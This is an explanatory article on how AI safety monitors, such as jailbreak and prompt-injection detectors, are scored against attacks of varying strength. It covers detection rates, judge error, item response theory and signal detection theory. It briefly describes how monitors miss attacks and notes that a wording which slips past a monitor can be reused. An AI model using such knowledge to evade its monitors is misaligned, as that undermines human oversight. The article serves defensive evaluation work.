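# Difficulty-adjusted scoring of AI safety monitors against attacks of varying strength

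## Why can a weaker monitor have the higher detection rate?

An AI safety monitor checks an AI model's inputs, outputs or actions and flags whatever it judges harmful. Developers put monitors around large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not always work. An input filter reads the user's request, and an output filter reads the model's answer. When a model works as an agent that runs programs or sends messages, a monitor can read those actions too. Other monitors look for particular kinds of misuse, such as jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a request worded so that the model complies where it would normally refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in material that the model reads, such as a web page. Some monitors are small classifiers trained only for monitoring, while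 others are general-purpose language models instructed to say whether a text is harmful.

Here, an attack is one harmful attempt that a monitor should flag, and a miss is an attack that it lets through. Testers run the monitor on a collection of attacks, called an attack set. The detection rate is the share of these attacks that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a monitor that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, came close to this in *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of 33 monitors from 17 developers. It had the highest detection rate on jailbreaks, 95.3%, but also flagged 81.9% of harmless prompts written in the same style.

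Much of the published work on jailbreaks reports an attack success rate rather than a detection rate. The attack success rate is the share of attacks, or of attackers' goals, for which the target model produces the harmful behaviour. It measures how the model responds to attacks, not how well a monitor detects them. A monitor can miss an attack that then fails against the model, or flag one that would have worked. Waibl and colleagues warn against scoring monitors on prompts built for testing models, because attackers often tuned those prompts to one target, and the monitor's score then partly reflects that target.

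### A detection rate is a weighted average

Flagging too freely is one way for a poor monitor to reach a high detection rate. There is another, which works even when two monitors have identical false-alarm rates. Suppose a share $w_k$ of an attack set consists of attacks of kind $k$, and the monitor catches a share $d_k$ of that kind. Then

$$\text{detection rate} = \sum_k w_k\, d_k .$$

Only the $d_k$ describe the monitor, because whoever built the attack set chose the weights $w_k$. Suppose there are two monitors and two kinds of attack, weak and strong.

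| | Weak attacks caught | Strong attacks caught | Attack set | Expected catches | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 90% | 40% | 90 weak, 10 strong | 81 + 4 | 85% |
| Monitor B | 95% | 60% | 30 weak, 70 strong | 28.5 + 42 | 70.5% |

B is better at detecting both kinds of attack, but its overall score is 14.5 points lower. If the testers swap the attack sets, A's score falls to 55% and B's rises to 91.5%. This pattern is called Simpson's paradox, and it can occur with a less lopsided mix than the one in the table. If B's attack set stays the same, A scores higher whenever more than 61% of A's attacks are weak.

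Adding more attacks in the same proportions does not help. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) points out that common datasets for testing language models hold only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that 75 successes in 150 attempts leave a 95% interval running from 0.417 to 0.583. The same arithmetic should hold for a monitor's catches. A million attacks would shrink the interval to almost nothing, but A would still be at 85% and B at 70.5%. The gap between them depends on which attacks are in the set. Beyer and colleagues found evaluations that used as few as 40 or 50 prompts from a larger dataset, and in many cases the researchers documented the selection poorly or not at all.

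The obvious remedy is to run both monitors on the same attacks. In the example this works for any mix, because B leads on both kinds. But real monitors can each lead on a different kind of attack, and then the ranking depends on the mix. In BELLS-O, the specialised detector PIGuard caught 53.5% of the benchmark's own jailbreaks and 91.8% of a public collection gathered from real use. GPT-5.4, a general OpenAI model prompted to act as a monitor, caught 83.4% and 73.6% respectively. GPT-5.4 leads by thirty points on the benchmark's own jailbreaks, while PIGuard leads by eighteen on the public collection. A buyer who saw only PIGuard's figure from the public collection and GPT-5.4's from the benchmark's own jailbreaks would put PIGuard first by eight points.

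The mix of prompts can decide a ranking even when every monitor faces the same test. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten monitors on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Qwen3Guard-8B ranked first with 85.3% overall, scoring 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B scored 55.5% overall, with 56.2% on the public prompts and 49.7% on the new ones. The new prompts made up a tenth of the test. If they had made up more than about 69% of it, and both monitors had kept the same scores on each part, Granite would have ranked above Qwen3Guard.

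These figures call for caution because they are accuracies, which also give credit for letting harmless prompts through, and nearly all the harmless prompts were in the public part. Granite caught only half of the harmful prompts overall and misclassified a third of the harmless ones, so it leads on the new prompts only because Qwen3Guard did so badly there.

Testers may not be able to sort attacks into weak and strong by reading them. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (2025), the report on an earlier version of the BELLS benchmark, some specialised monitors recognised known jailbreak patterns but had detection rates close to zero on harmful questions asked outright, which look to a human reader like the weakest attacks.

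### When two rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses the general problem for attack success rates, and therefore for target models rather than monitors. Applying its argument to monitors is an inference, but it seems fairly safe because a detection rate is also the share of attacks that some rule puts in one of two categories.

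Chouldechova and colleagues start with the example of a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive, against 40% on the old one. These figures are accurate for the patients in the trial, but the claim that the new treatment is better is about a wider population. The percentages only estimate quantities in that population, which statisticians call estimands. If one percentage were survival after two years and the other survival after three, the comparison would be invalid however many patients took part. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that people who compare attack success rates often make this mistake.

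To say exactly what a success rate estimates, they define a probabilistic threat model $\mathcal{M} = (s, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{C})$. The success criterion $s$ is an ideal rule that marks each response to a harmful request as a success (1) or not (0). The goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$ gives the requests that attackers might make and how often each comes up. The conditions $\mathcal{C}$ cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints. For a target system $L$ that answers a request $P$ with $L(P)$, the simplest estimand is the probability of success on one try:

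$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\, s(L(P); P) = 1 \,\big].$$

Two observed detection rates support a comparison if they meet two requirements. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the quantities being estimated (the estimands) are worth comparing. The second is measurement validity, which means that each observed rate measures its estimand. The comparison between monitors A and B lacks conceptual coherence. One rate is the share of attacks caught when nine in ten are weak, and the other is the share caught when seven in ten are strong. These would be different quantities even without measurement error.

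An unequal number of tries can break coherence just as easily. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss an earlier study that reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own attack method and 0.31 for a rival. The study's own method had 392 responses per goal from which a success could be picked, while the rival had only one. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is $1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$.

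They then put 100 harmful requests, unaltered, to Llama 2 chat models and drew 49 responses to each request under each of 49 settings, most of which varied the randomness of the output. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 except at the highest randomness, while the rate for at least one success in 49 rose steadily as randomness increased. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on a given try, but it raised others from almost no chance to a small one, and a small chance on each try becomes a likely success over 49 tries. In a further run, 50 responses to each of 160 unaltered requests gave a success rate of 0.83 on the 7-billion-parameter model. In the study that published those requests, the best of 17 purpose-built attack methods had reached 0.88, and most of the others had scored below 0.6. The two studies used different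 judges of success, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that changing how many responses each attack method could collect, and how its tries were arranged, reversed the ranking of two methods. Against Vicuna-7B, one method led the other by 64% to 32% before the changes and trailed by 16% to 66% after them. The researchers ran each version once and do not claim statistical significance, though an 82-point swing in the gap on 50 requests is hard to attribute to chance. A monitor's detection rate must likewise depend on how many tries the attacker gets.

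Like the success criterion, the rule for what counts as a flag affects a monitor's detection rate. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined a detector with three possible outcomes, one of which was to refer the case onward. In the same run, the detection rate was 94.77% and the false-alarm rate 11.70% when referrals counted as flags, compared with 0.80% and 1.51% when they did not.

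Lakera Guard's 81.9% depends on a similar decision. BELLS-O labels a harmless request as harmless even when it is written in the form of a jailbreak. A tester who wanted monitors to catch that form in any request would count many of the same flags as correct.

### Wrong labels and wrong verdicts

The first threat to measurement validity is that some requests used as attacks don't ask for anything prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 "harmful" requests mentioned above, each of which was supposed to break a provider's usage policy. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests filed under political activities, they judged that complying would be a clear violation for one, borderline for seven and plainly allowed for two. A model that answers permitted requests gets a high attack success rate without violating the policy.

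For a monitor the damage runs the other way, if one may extend the point. Let a share $m$ of the supposed attacks be harmless, and suppose the monitor flags those at its false-alarm rate $f$. If it catches a share $d$ of the real attacks, its reported detection rate is

$$(1-m)\,d + m f .$$

With $m = 0.2$, a monitor that catches 90% of real attacks and flags 2% of harmless cases gets a reported detection rate of 72.4%. On the same test, a monitor that catches 85% of real attacks and flags half of all harmless cases gets 78%. The second monitor is worse in both respects but scores higher because the test counts its false alarms as catches.

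Errors also enter through the judge, which in this literature means the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. Judges stand in for the ideal criterion $s$, and they make mistakes in both directions. Write TPR for the share of true successes that the judge marks as successes, and FPR for the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. True successes make up a share $\alpha$ of the cases and failures the remaining $1-\alpha$, so for single tries the expected attack success rate (ASR) is

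$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

If the judge's error rates differ between two systems, the observed rates will generally differ even when $\alpha$ does not. Chouldechova and colleagues show that this can happen even when the judge is equally accurate on both systems. In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time against each system and the judge is right in 80% of cases on each, but the expected observed rates are 0.46 and 0.60. These rates imply that the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on one system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the other. They also cite a real case in which two judges often misread a harmless habit of Claude 2.1 as harmful behaviour, an error that was rare on other models.

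The size of such errors depends on the attack. Nguyen and colleagues scored attacks in low-resource languages (languages with little text for a model to learn from) against three models. A keyword rule, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave a success rate of 96.0%. A language model following written scoring instructions gave 2.7%. Among eight kinds of attack, these ranked first under the keyword rule and last under the language model. Most of the error seems to come from the keyword rule, since 31 of the 50 responses the researchers checked by hand merely translated the request. However, nobody had validated the language model as a judge in that setting.

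*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) kept attacks and model responses fixed in Garak, a widely used testing tool, and changed only the judge. The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of cases in 22 of 25 attack categories, and reported success rates could move by up to 33 points.

In principle one can undo the bias. Solving the formula for the true rate gives

$$\alpha = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}},$$

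which returns 0.5 for both systems in the example. This takes separate error rates for each system, and those have to come from human labels. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) recommends reporting a judge's errors on a human-labelled sample for this sort of reason, having found three language-model judges that recognised anywhere from 6% to 65% of the true successes. The correction also breaks down for a bad enough judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports, from a human audit, that leading judges did no better on average than a coin flip under the conditions of adversarial tests. For a judge that is literally a coin flip, TPR equals FPR, $\alpha$ drops out of the expected rate, and no correction can bring it back.

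All of this evidence on judges concerns target models. Once the tester has settled what counts as a flag from a monitor, the flag needs no interpretation, so a test with reliable labels doesn't need a judge of success. But the problem returns when programs write or label the test cases, and BELLS-O provides direct evidence of this for a monitor. In a first run, a small Mistral model acting as a monitor detected about 97% of harmful cases and easily ranked first, but an uncensored Mistral model had written 380 of the test cases. After the researchers had another model paraphrase those cases, the monitor's overall rate fell to 94%, while no other monitor's score changed materially. The three-point advantage was modest, but only one monitor had it, and a larger test built the same way would not have removed it.

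Even with accurate labels, a fixed rule for flags and the same number of tries for everyone, a detection rate is still an average weighted by the mix of attacks in the test. This is not a problem for someone who knows the traffic a monitor will face, because the average over that traffic is the quantity they want. Chouldechova and colleagues accept comparisons on those terms. They object to attack sets assembled by rule of thumb with no attempt to match difficulty, which may give a system a beginner's test on one topic and a graduate-level test on another.

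Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, treats each attack as an exam question with its own difficulty. The chapter is about models that resist attacks, but the same approach applies to monitors that catch them. Examiners developed item response theory, a family of statistical models, to compare students who sat different exams. Here, too, the aim is to measure how good a monitor is, apart from the attacks it happened to face.

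## How does item response theory separate a monitor's ability from an attack's difficulty?

In 1951 the Danish Ministry of Social Affairs wanted a study of 125 young adults who had struggled with reading at school in Copenhagen. They had taken reading tests throughout their school years, each with a text roughly suited to their level at the time, so most had moved on to harder texts as they improved. A pupil could make as many errors at twelve as at ten and still have become a much better reader. Georg Rasch, the statistician who took on the problem, described it in *On Specific Objectivity* (1977). Comparing monitors A and B raises the same problem, because their scores also come from tests of unequal difficulty.

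Rasch ran a separate experiment in which about 500 schoolchildren each read two or three of the texts. The children's error counts on one text were roughly proportional to their counts on the next. He could therefore write a child's expected number of errors as the product of two numbers, one for the child's weakness as a reader and one for the text's difficulty. For questions with right and wrong answers, he applied the same idea to the odds of a right answer. The result is now called the Rasch model, and it is the simplest model in item response theory (IRT), where "item" means a test question.

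### The Rasch model

Let a monitor take the place of the pupil and an attack the place of the question. The Rasch model gives the chance that the monitor catches the attack:

$$P(\text{catch}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(\theta-b))}.$$

Here $\theta$ (theta) is the monitor's ability, $b$ is the attack's difficulty, and exp is the exponential function. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and the chance that the monitor catches the attack depends only on the difference between them. When $\theta = b$, that chance is one half, so an attack's difficulty is the ability a monitor needs to catch it half the time.

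The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, the chance of a catch divided by the chance of a miss. The natural logarithm of the odds is the logit, and under the Rasch model it equals $\theta - b$. The logit is also the unit of the scale. A monitor that gains one logit of ability multiplies its odds of catching any given attack by $e$, about 2.72. For a monitor with $\theta = 1$, the model gives these chances:

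| Attack difficulty $b$ | $\theta - b$ | Odds of a catch | Chance of a catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

A response curve plots the chance of catching one attack against the monitor's ability. It is S-shaped, rising from near 0 for very weak monitors to near 1 for very able ones, and is steepest where the monitor's ability equals the attack's difficulty. A harder attack has the same curve shifted to the right.

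Because the curve is flat at both ends, an attack reveals little about monitors whose ability is far above or below its difficulty. In *On Specific Objectivity*, Rasch gives the example of dropping two ashtrays from six heights. Both survive the two lowest drops and break at the two highest, so only the middle heights show that the heavy ashtray is more solid than the light one.

### Scoring two monitors on different attacks

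Suppose monitor X catches 9 of 10 attacks of difficulty −1, and monitor Y catches 6 of 10 attacks of difficulty 2. When all the attacks have the same difficulty, the best-fitting ability is the one at which the model's chance of a catch equals the observed share. This gives $\theta = b + \ln(\text{catches}/\text{misses})$, so

$$\theta_X = -1 + \ln 9 = 1.20, \qquad \theta_Y = 2 + \ln 1.5 = 2.41.$$

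Y has higher ability than X, although Y's detection rate is 60% and X's is 90%. Based on these abilities, if the monitors swapped attacks, X should catch about 31% of the hard ones and Y about 97% of the easy ones.

Adjusting for difficulty makes the comparison fair, but ten attacks per monitor are too few to trust the result. The standard error of an ability estimate, its typical error from chance alone, is $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$ here, where $n$ is the number of attacks and $p$ is the detection rate. It is 1.05 for X and 0.65 for Y, so the gap of 1.21 is about one standard error of the difference. With 100 attacks per monitor and the same detection rates, the gap would be about three standard errors.

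If the attacks differ in difficulty, a monitor's estimated ability is the value of $\theta$ at which the expected number of catches equals the actual number. A monitor that catches every attack has no finite estimate, because a higher $\theta$ always fits its results slightly better. One remedy is to assume in advance that abilities follow a bell curve and report the most probable ability given that curve and the results. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) does this for 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, though it tests the models themselves rather than monitors.

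### Estimating abilities and difficulties together

The example assumed the difficulties were known. Usually testers know neither the difficulties nor the abilities, and have only a grid with a row for each monitor, a column for each attack, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell for a catch or a miss. They have to estimate both together, because they can't judge how hard an attack is without knowing how able the monitors that missed it are, and vice versa. A computer does this by searching for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed grid most probable. This is feasible because the grid has far more cells than there are unknowns. For example, ten monitors and 200 attacks give 2,000 outcomes from which to estimate 210 numbers.

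Fonseca Rivera and colleagues first estimate the properties of the benchmark prompts, averaging over an assumed bell curve of abilities, and then estimate each model's ability with those properties held fixed. Others estimate the properties and abilities together. With few monitors, the difficulty estimates are unreliable, which is a problem for calibration.

Analysts have to choose where to put zero on the scale, because no amount of data can determine it. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves each $\theta - b$ the same, and so each probability. The usual choice of zero is the average ability or the average difficulty. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of the textbook on measuring AI systems, compares the scale to degrees Celsius, where differences are meaningful but ratios are not. Y's ability of 2.41 is about twice X's 1.20, but after a shift of 5 the two abilities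 are 7.41 and 6.20, and only the gap of 1.21 is unchanged. If zero is the average ability of the monitors in the study, adding a few strong monitors lowers the ability numbers of the existing monitors, even though the existing monitors have not changed.

### Local independence

The search calculates the probability of a whole grid by multiplying the probabilities of its cells. This is valid only if the outcomes are independent once ability and difficulty are fixed, an assumption called local independence. Rasch assumed in 1961 that a person's answer to one question does not affect their chance of answering another correctly, and that different people's answers are also independent.

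Under this assumption, two monitors can tend to miss the same attacks because some attacks are hard, but nothing else ties their misses together. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) provides some evidence on this. It reports attacks on a language model protected by each of seven safeguards in turn. Five were monitors in the sense used here, and the other two changed how the model was prompted or sampled. The outcome was whether the attack got a harmful response, so it depended on the model as well as the safeguard. Among pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard classifier, 71% of the association between failures disappeared after adjusting for how readily the unprotected model produced each harmful behaviour. On a second model that was harder to attack, difficulty explained about half as much. Difficulty can evidently account for a large part of shared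 failure, but one can't assume that it accounts for all of it.

Similar attacks can break the model's assumption that results on different attacks are independent once ability and difficulty are accounted for. If ten attacks are rewordings of one request, a monitor that recognises the request may catch all ten. The model will then treat the results as ten pieces of evidence, though they amount to little more than one. The ability estimate moves too far, and its standard error is too small. Testers can check for this by fitting the model and seeing whether the leftover errors on pairs of attacks are correlated.

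### Why the choice of attacks drops out

Take two monitors with abilities $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ facing the same attack. Their odds of catching it are $\exp(\theta_1 - b)$ and $\exp(\theta_2 - b)$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{\text{odds for monitor 1}}{\text{odds for monitor 2}} = \exp(\theta_1-\theta_2).$$

The attack's difficulty cancels out of the ratio between two monitors' odds of detection. A monitor of ability 2 has a detection rate 7 percentage points higher than a monitor of ability 1 on attacks of difficulty −1, and 23 points higher on attacks of difficulty 2, but the odds ratio is 2.72 in both cases.

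The same cancellation gives a way to compare two monitors without estimating any difficulties. The psychometrician Masters, in *Key to Objective Measurement*, sorts two people's answers to the same questions into a two-by-two table. For monitors, the cells that matter are $N_{10}$, the number of attacks that only the first monitor caught, and $N_{01}$, the number that only the second caught. On every attack, whatever its difficulty, the first outcome is $\exp(\theta_1 - \theta_2)$ times as probable as the second. So

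$$\theta_1-\theta_2 \approx \ln\frac{N_{10}}{N_{01}}.$$

If one monitor catches 30 attacks that a second misses, and the second catches 10 that the first misses, the first monitor's ability is higher by about $\ln 3 = 1.10$ logits. Attacks that both caught or both missed don't affect this estimate. Likewise, among monitors that caught exactly one of two attacks, the proportion that caught each attack depends on the difference in the attacks' difficulty, not on the monitors' ability.

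In 1959 Rasch showed a version of his mathematics to the economist Ragnar Frisch, who was astonished that the person's ability dropped out of the formula. Rasch had worked out the mathematics some years earlier, but he saw its importance only after Frisch's reaction. He later called such comparisons specifically objective, meaning that within a stated set of people and questions, the comparison of two people does not depend on which questions they answered. Similarly, the choice of attacks affects how precisely testers can compare two monitors, but it does not favour either one. If the monitors faced entirely different attacks, the testers still need to put the difficulties on one scale, as in the example of X and Y.

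These conclusions hold only as far as the model fits the data, and for some monitors it clearly does not. In BELLS-O, GPT-5.4 led PIGuard by about 1.5 logits on one collection of jailbreaks and trailed it by about 1.4 on another. Under the Rasch model, the more able monitor has the higher expected detection rate on every attack set, so a reversal that large should not happen. A single ability cannot describe both monitors, but some versions of IRT use several abilities for such cases.

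### Discrimination

The Rasch model gives every attack a response curve of the same steepness. The two-parameter model drops this restriction by adding a discrimination, $a$, for each attack:

$$P(\text{catch}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-a(\theta-b))}.$$

Difficulty is still the ability at which a monitor has a one-half chance of catching the attack, and the slope of the curve there is $a/4$. Suppose two attacks have difficulty 0, one with $a = 2$ and the other with $a = 0.5$. A monitor of ability 1 catches the first with probability 0.88 and the second with probability 0.62. For a monitor of ability −1, the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.38. The gap between the monitors is 0.76 on the first attack and 0.24 on the second, so the first separates them much more sharply. Because the curves cross, the abler monitor is more likely to catch the first attack than the second, while the reverse is true for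 the weaker monitor. If $a = 1$ for every attack, the formula reduces to the Rasch model.

With the extra parameter, the model keeps only part of the property Rasch valued, that comparisons between monitors do not depend on the attacks used. The gap between two monitors in logits is now $a(\theta_1 - \theta_2)$, so their order is the same on every attack, but the size of the gap varies with the attack's discrimination $a$. The unit of the ability scale also becomes arbitrary, as its zero already was, because an analyst can double every ability and difficulty and halve every discrimination without changing any prediction.

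Evidence from safety benchmarks for language models supports the two-parameter model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted it to 5,067 prompts and found that discriminations varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark. Statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks. Adding a third parameter, a floor for lucky guesses, improved the fit on only one benchmark by one common criterion and on none by a stricter one. It is not yet known whether attacks on monitors vary as much in discrimination, though it would be surprising if they did not vary at all.

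### From models that resist to monitors that catch

Stanford AIMS Lab applies the two-parameter model to adversarial testing. The test taker is a language model, and a right answer is a response that resists the attack. Ability becomes robustness, and difficulty becomes the strength of the attack:

$$P(\text{resist}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\alpha(\theta^{(\text{adv})}-\beta^{(\text{atk})})\big)}.$$

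Here $\theta^{(\text{adv})}$ is the model's robustness, $\beta^{(\text{atk})}$ is the attack's strength, and $\alpha$ is the attack's discrimination. Most models resist attacks with a strength far below zero, and only the most robust models resist attacks with a strength far above zero.

The same equation should also work for monitors, with "catch" in place of "resist", though this is an inference. An attack's difficulty for a monitor can differ from its strength against a model, so testers have to estimate it from monitors' results. Some specialised monitors in the first BELLS study missed nearly all harmful questions asked outright, which a well-trained model would probably refuse. Conversely, an attack that defeats most models may contain an odd string of text that a simple filter detects easily.

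The probability also has a different meaning for some monitors. Testers can run the same attack a hundred times against a language model that samples its answers at random, and count how often the model resists. Many classifiers return the same verdict every time, so for them a 50% probability means that the monitor catches about half of the attacks at that difficulty.

Researchers applied IRT to classifiers well before anyone applied it to language models' safety. *$\beta^3$-IRT* (2019) treats classifiers as the test takers and the cases they classify as the questions, as does *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation* (2025). A monitor is a classifier, so at least this part of applying IRT to monitors is well supported.

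A closer precedent comes from a study in education, where the test takers were models judging somebody else's text, as a monitor does. In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models as graders of pupils' and students' short answers in science. Each grader gave every answer one of five labels, such as "contradictory" or "irrelevant", and was right if the label matched an expert's. Several answers belonged to the same question, which threatens local independence, so the researchers added a term to the Rasch model for each grader's strength or weakness on each question.

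To check how stable the estimates were, they split the answers into random halves and fitted the model to each. The two sets of ability estimates correlated at 0.99 or higher on both datasets. When they split the graders instead, the two sets of difficulty estimates correlated at about 0.79. This difference is expected because each ability estimate is based on a great many answers, while each difficulty estimate is based on at most 17 verdicts. A study of monitors would probably show the same difference.

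Another of their findings fits the Rasch model poorly. In a plain Rasch model, two graders of equal ability have the same expected accuracy at every difficulty, but graders with similar overall accuracy lost accuracy at different rates as the answers became harder. Among the graders the researchers single out, the best was right 16.6% of the time on the hardest fifth of one dataset and the worst 2.1%. The researchers sorted the answers by difficulties estimated from the same verdicts, which guarantees some fall in accuracy but not the differences between graders.

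Graders also differ from monitors because a grader that gives every answer the same label will be wrong about most of them, while a monitor that flags everything is right about every attack. Such a monitor's estimated ability will grow towards infinity under both the Rasch and the two-parameter model. Stanford AIMS Lab similarly warns that a model that refuses every sensitive request looks robust, and recommends adding harmless requests to the test.

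Studies of language models as judges do not all use $\theta$ for the judge's ability. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses $\theta$ for the quality of the text being judged, and its "questions" are differently worded prompts to the judge.

### Is ability only a modelling choice?

A detection rate is at least a count of something that happened. Nobody observes an ability, and its value depends on the model that the analyst chose. The two-parameter model can even give different abilities to monitors with equal detection rates on identical attacks. Take 40 attacks of difficulty 0, half with discrimination 2 and half with 0.5:

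| | Caught of 20 with $a=2$ | Caught of 20 with $a=0.5$ | Detection rate | Ability, Rasch | Ability, two-parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor P | 15 | 5 | 50% | 0 | 0.37 |
| Monitor Q | 5 | 15 | 50% | 0 | −0.37 |

For a given set of attacks, the Rasch model estimates ability from the number of catches alone, so two monitors with equal catch rates always tie. The two-parameter model weights each catch by the attack's discrimination, which gives monitor P a weighted total of 32.5 and monitor Q a total of 17.5. The difference in their estimated abilities is more than twice its standard error, so it is hard to dismiss as noise. Someone who thinks both monitors did equally well will still say the difference is an artifact of the model.

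Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that this dependence applies to AI evaluation more widely. A score is evidence of capability only under some theory of what capability is, and evaluators seldom state theirs. Evaluators who report average accuracy are in effect assuming that every question is equally informative. IRT assumes instead that a hidden ability generates the answers. Other theories from psychology describe a test taker by a list of separate skills, some of which may depend on others. Jo and Wilson do not think any of these theories is best in general. They want evaluators to state and justify their choice, and to check whether their conclusions hold under another plausible theory.

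They also doubt that the theories fit AI systems without changes. Each theory treats errors as random once ability is fixed, but language models fail systematically when a question's wording or format changes. This seems the harder problem for monitors, because an attacker who finds a wording that gets past the monitor can reuse it.

Their experiment counts less against IRT than their argument does. They tested seven open language models on eight tasks, and average accuracy and IRT generally ranked the models alike. One Qwen model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a lower ability on one of them, because that task had easier questions. Adjusting for difficulty is meant to correct for such differences between tests. The example doesn't show the problem with P and Q, which face the same attacks and are separated only by the attacks' discriminations.

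A defender of IRT can reply that using the detection rate also involves a choice of model. Stanford AIMS Lab presents a theorem about models in which the chance of success depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. The Rasch model is the only one of these in which the number of successes contains all the information about ability. Anyone who treats a detection rate as a full summary of a monitor's ability is therefore relying on the Rasch model or something close to it, even if they have not fitted it. The reply does not apply to someone who only wants the detection rate on known traffic, since that person makes no claim about ability.

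The choice also seems to matter little for rankings when every system takes the same test. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted the two-parameter model to six safety benchmarks, again with language models as test takers. On every benchmark, the rank correlation between ability and the plain share of safe responses was at least 0.97, where 1 means identical order, so cases like P and Q must be rare or small in those data.

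Distances between models changed much more than their order. On one benchmark of 1,000 prompts, 67 of 77 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time, but their abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues interpret this spread as better resolution among the safest models. The spread also rests on little evidence, because a score of 0.999 on that benchmark means one unsafe response, and a second would have noticeably lowered the model's ability.

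Psychometricians disagree about what to do when questions differ in discrimination. Followers of Rasch treat his model as a standard that a good test should meet, and they remove questions that violate it. Others keep the questions and choose a model that fits them, arguing that removal discards information. Removing attacks from a monitor's test set is risky because an attack that fits the model badly may still be one the monitor needs to catch.

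Weighting by discrimination carries a related risk, because discrimination measures how well an attack separates the monitors in the panel used to estimate it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, object to IRT partly because its parameters depend so strongly on the systems tested. They instead rate each task's demands against written rubrics, so that a system's measured ability does not depend on which other systems took the test. Their rubrics cover areas such as reasoning and knowledge, so someone would have to write and check new ones for attacks.

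Discrimination also does not depend on how much harm an attack would do. If able and weak monitors catch a very damaging attack about equally often, the two-parameter model gives that attack almost no weight. This is reasonable for ranking monitors by a shared ability, but a developer deciding whether to rely on a particular monitor would want to know how often it misses that attack.

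## How should false alarms enter the score?

Any monitor can catch more attacks by flagging more readily. If testers estimate ability from attacks alone, this raises the estimate even though the monitor is no better at telling harmful from harmless. A monitor that flags everything gets an unlimited ability estimate, and milder cases are harder to spot.

An attack set without harmless cases can't show whether a monitor can tell attacks from harmless activity, because a monitor that flags everything would score 100%. Memory tests can have the same defect. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) describes a participant who studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again, and answers "yes" every time when asked whether the face was on the list. The participant scores 100% but may have an excellent memory or none at all. The test also needs new faces, which Wixted notes researchers still leave out surprisingly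 often.

### Separation and threshold

Signal detection theory assumes that each case gives the observer a randomly varying amount of evidence, and that the observer says "yes" when that amount exceeds a threshold. For a monitor, the evidence is a suspicion score. Many classifiers compute one, but for a language model that answers only "harmful" or "harmless", the score is hypothetical.

Suppose the scores on harmless cases follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. On attacks of difficulty $b$ the curve has the same width, but its mean is $d - b$. The number $d$ is the monitor's separation, the distance between the average harmless case and the average attack of difficulty 0. Harder attacks get lower scores, so they look more like harmless cases. The monitor flags every case that scores above its threshold $c$. If $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$,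 then

$$\text{detection rate} = \Phi(d-b-c), \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \Phi(-c).$$

The first formula is the Rasch model with a slightly different S-shaped curve, and the monitor's ability in it is

$$\theta = d - c.$$

(One unit on this scale is about 1.7 logits.) Ability estimated from attacks alone is therefore the separation $d$ minus the threshold $c$. Testing more attacks cannot provide separate estimates of $d$ and $c$, because adding 1 to both leaves every detection probability unchanged.

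Take a new pair of monitors, P and Q:

| | Separation $d$ | Threshold $c$ | False-alarm rate | Attack-only ability $d-c$ | Attacks of difficulty 0 caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor P | 2.5 | 2.33 | 1% | 0.17 | 57% |
| Monitor Q | 1.5 | 0.84 | 20% | 0.66 | 75% |

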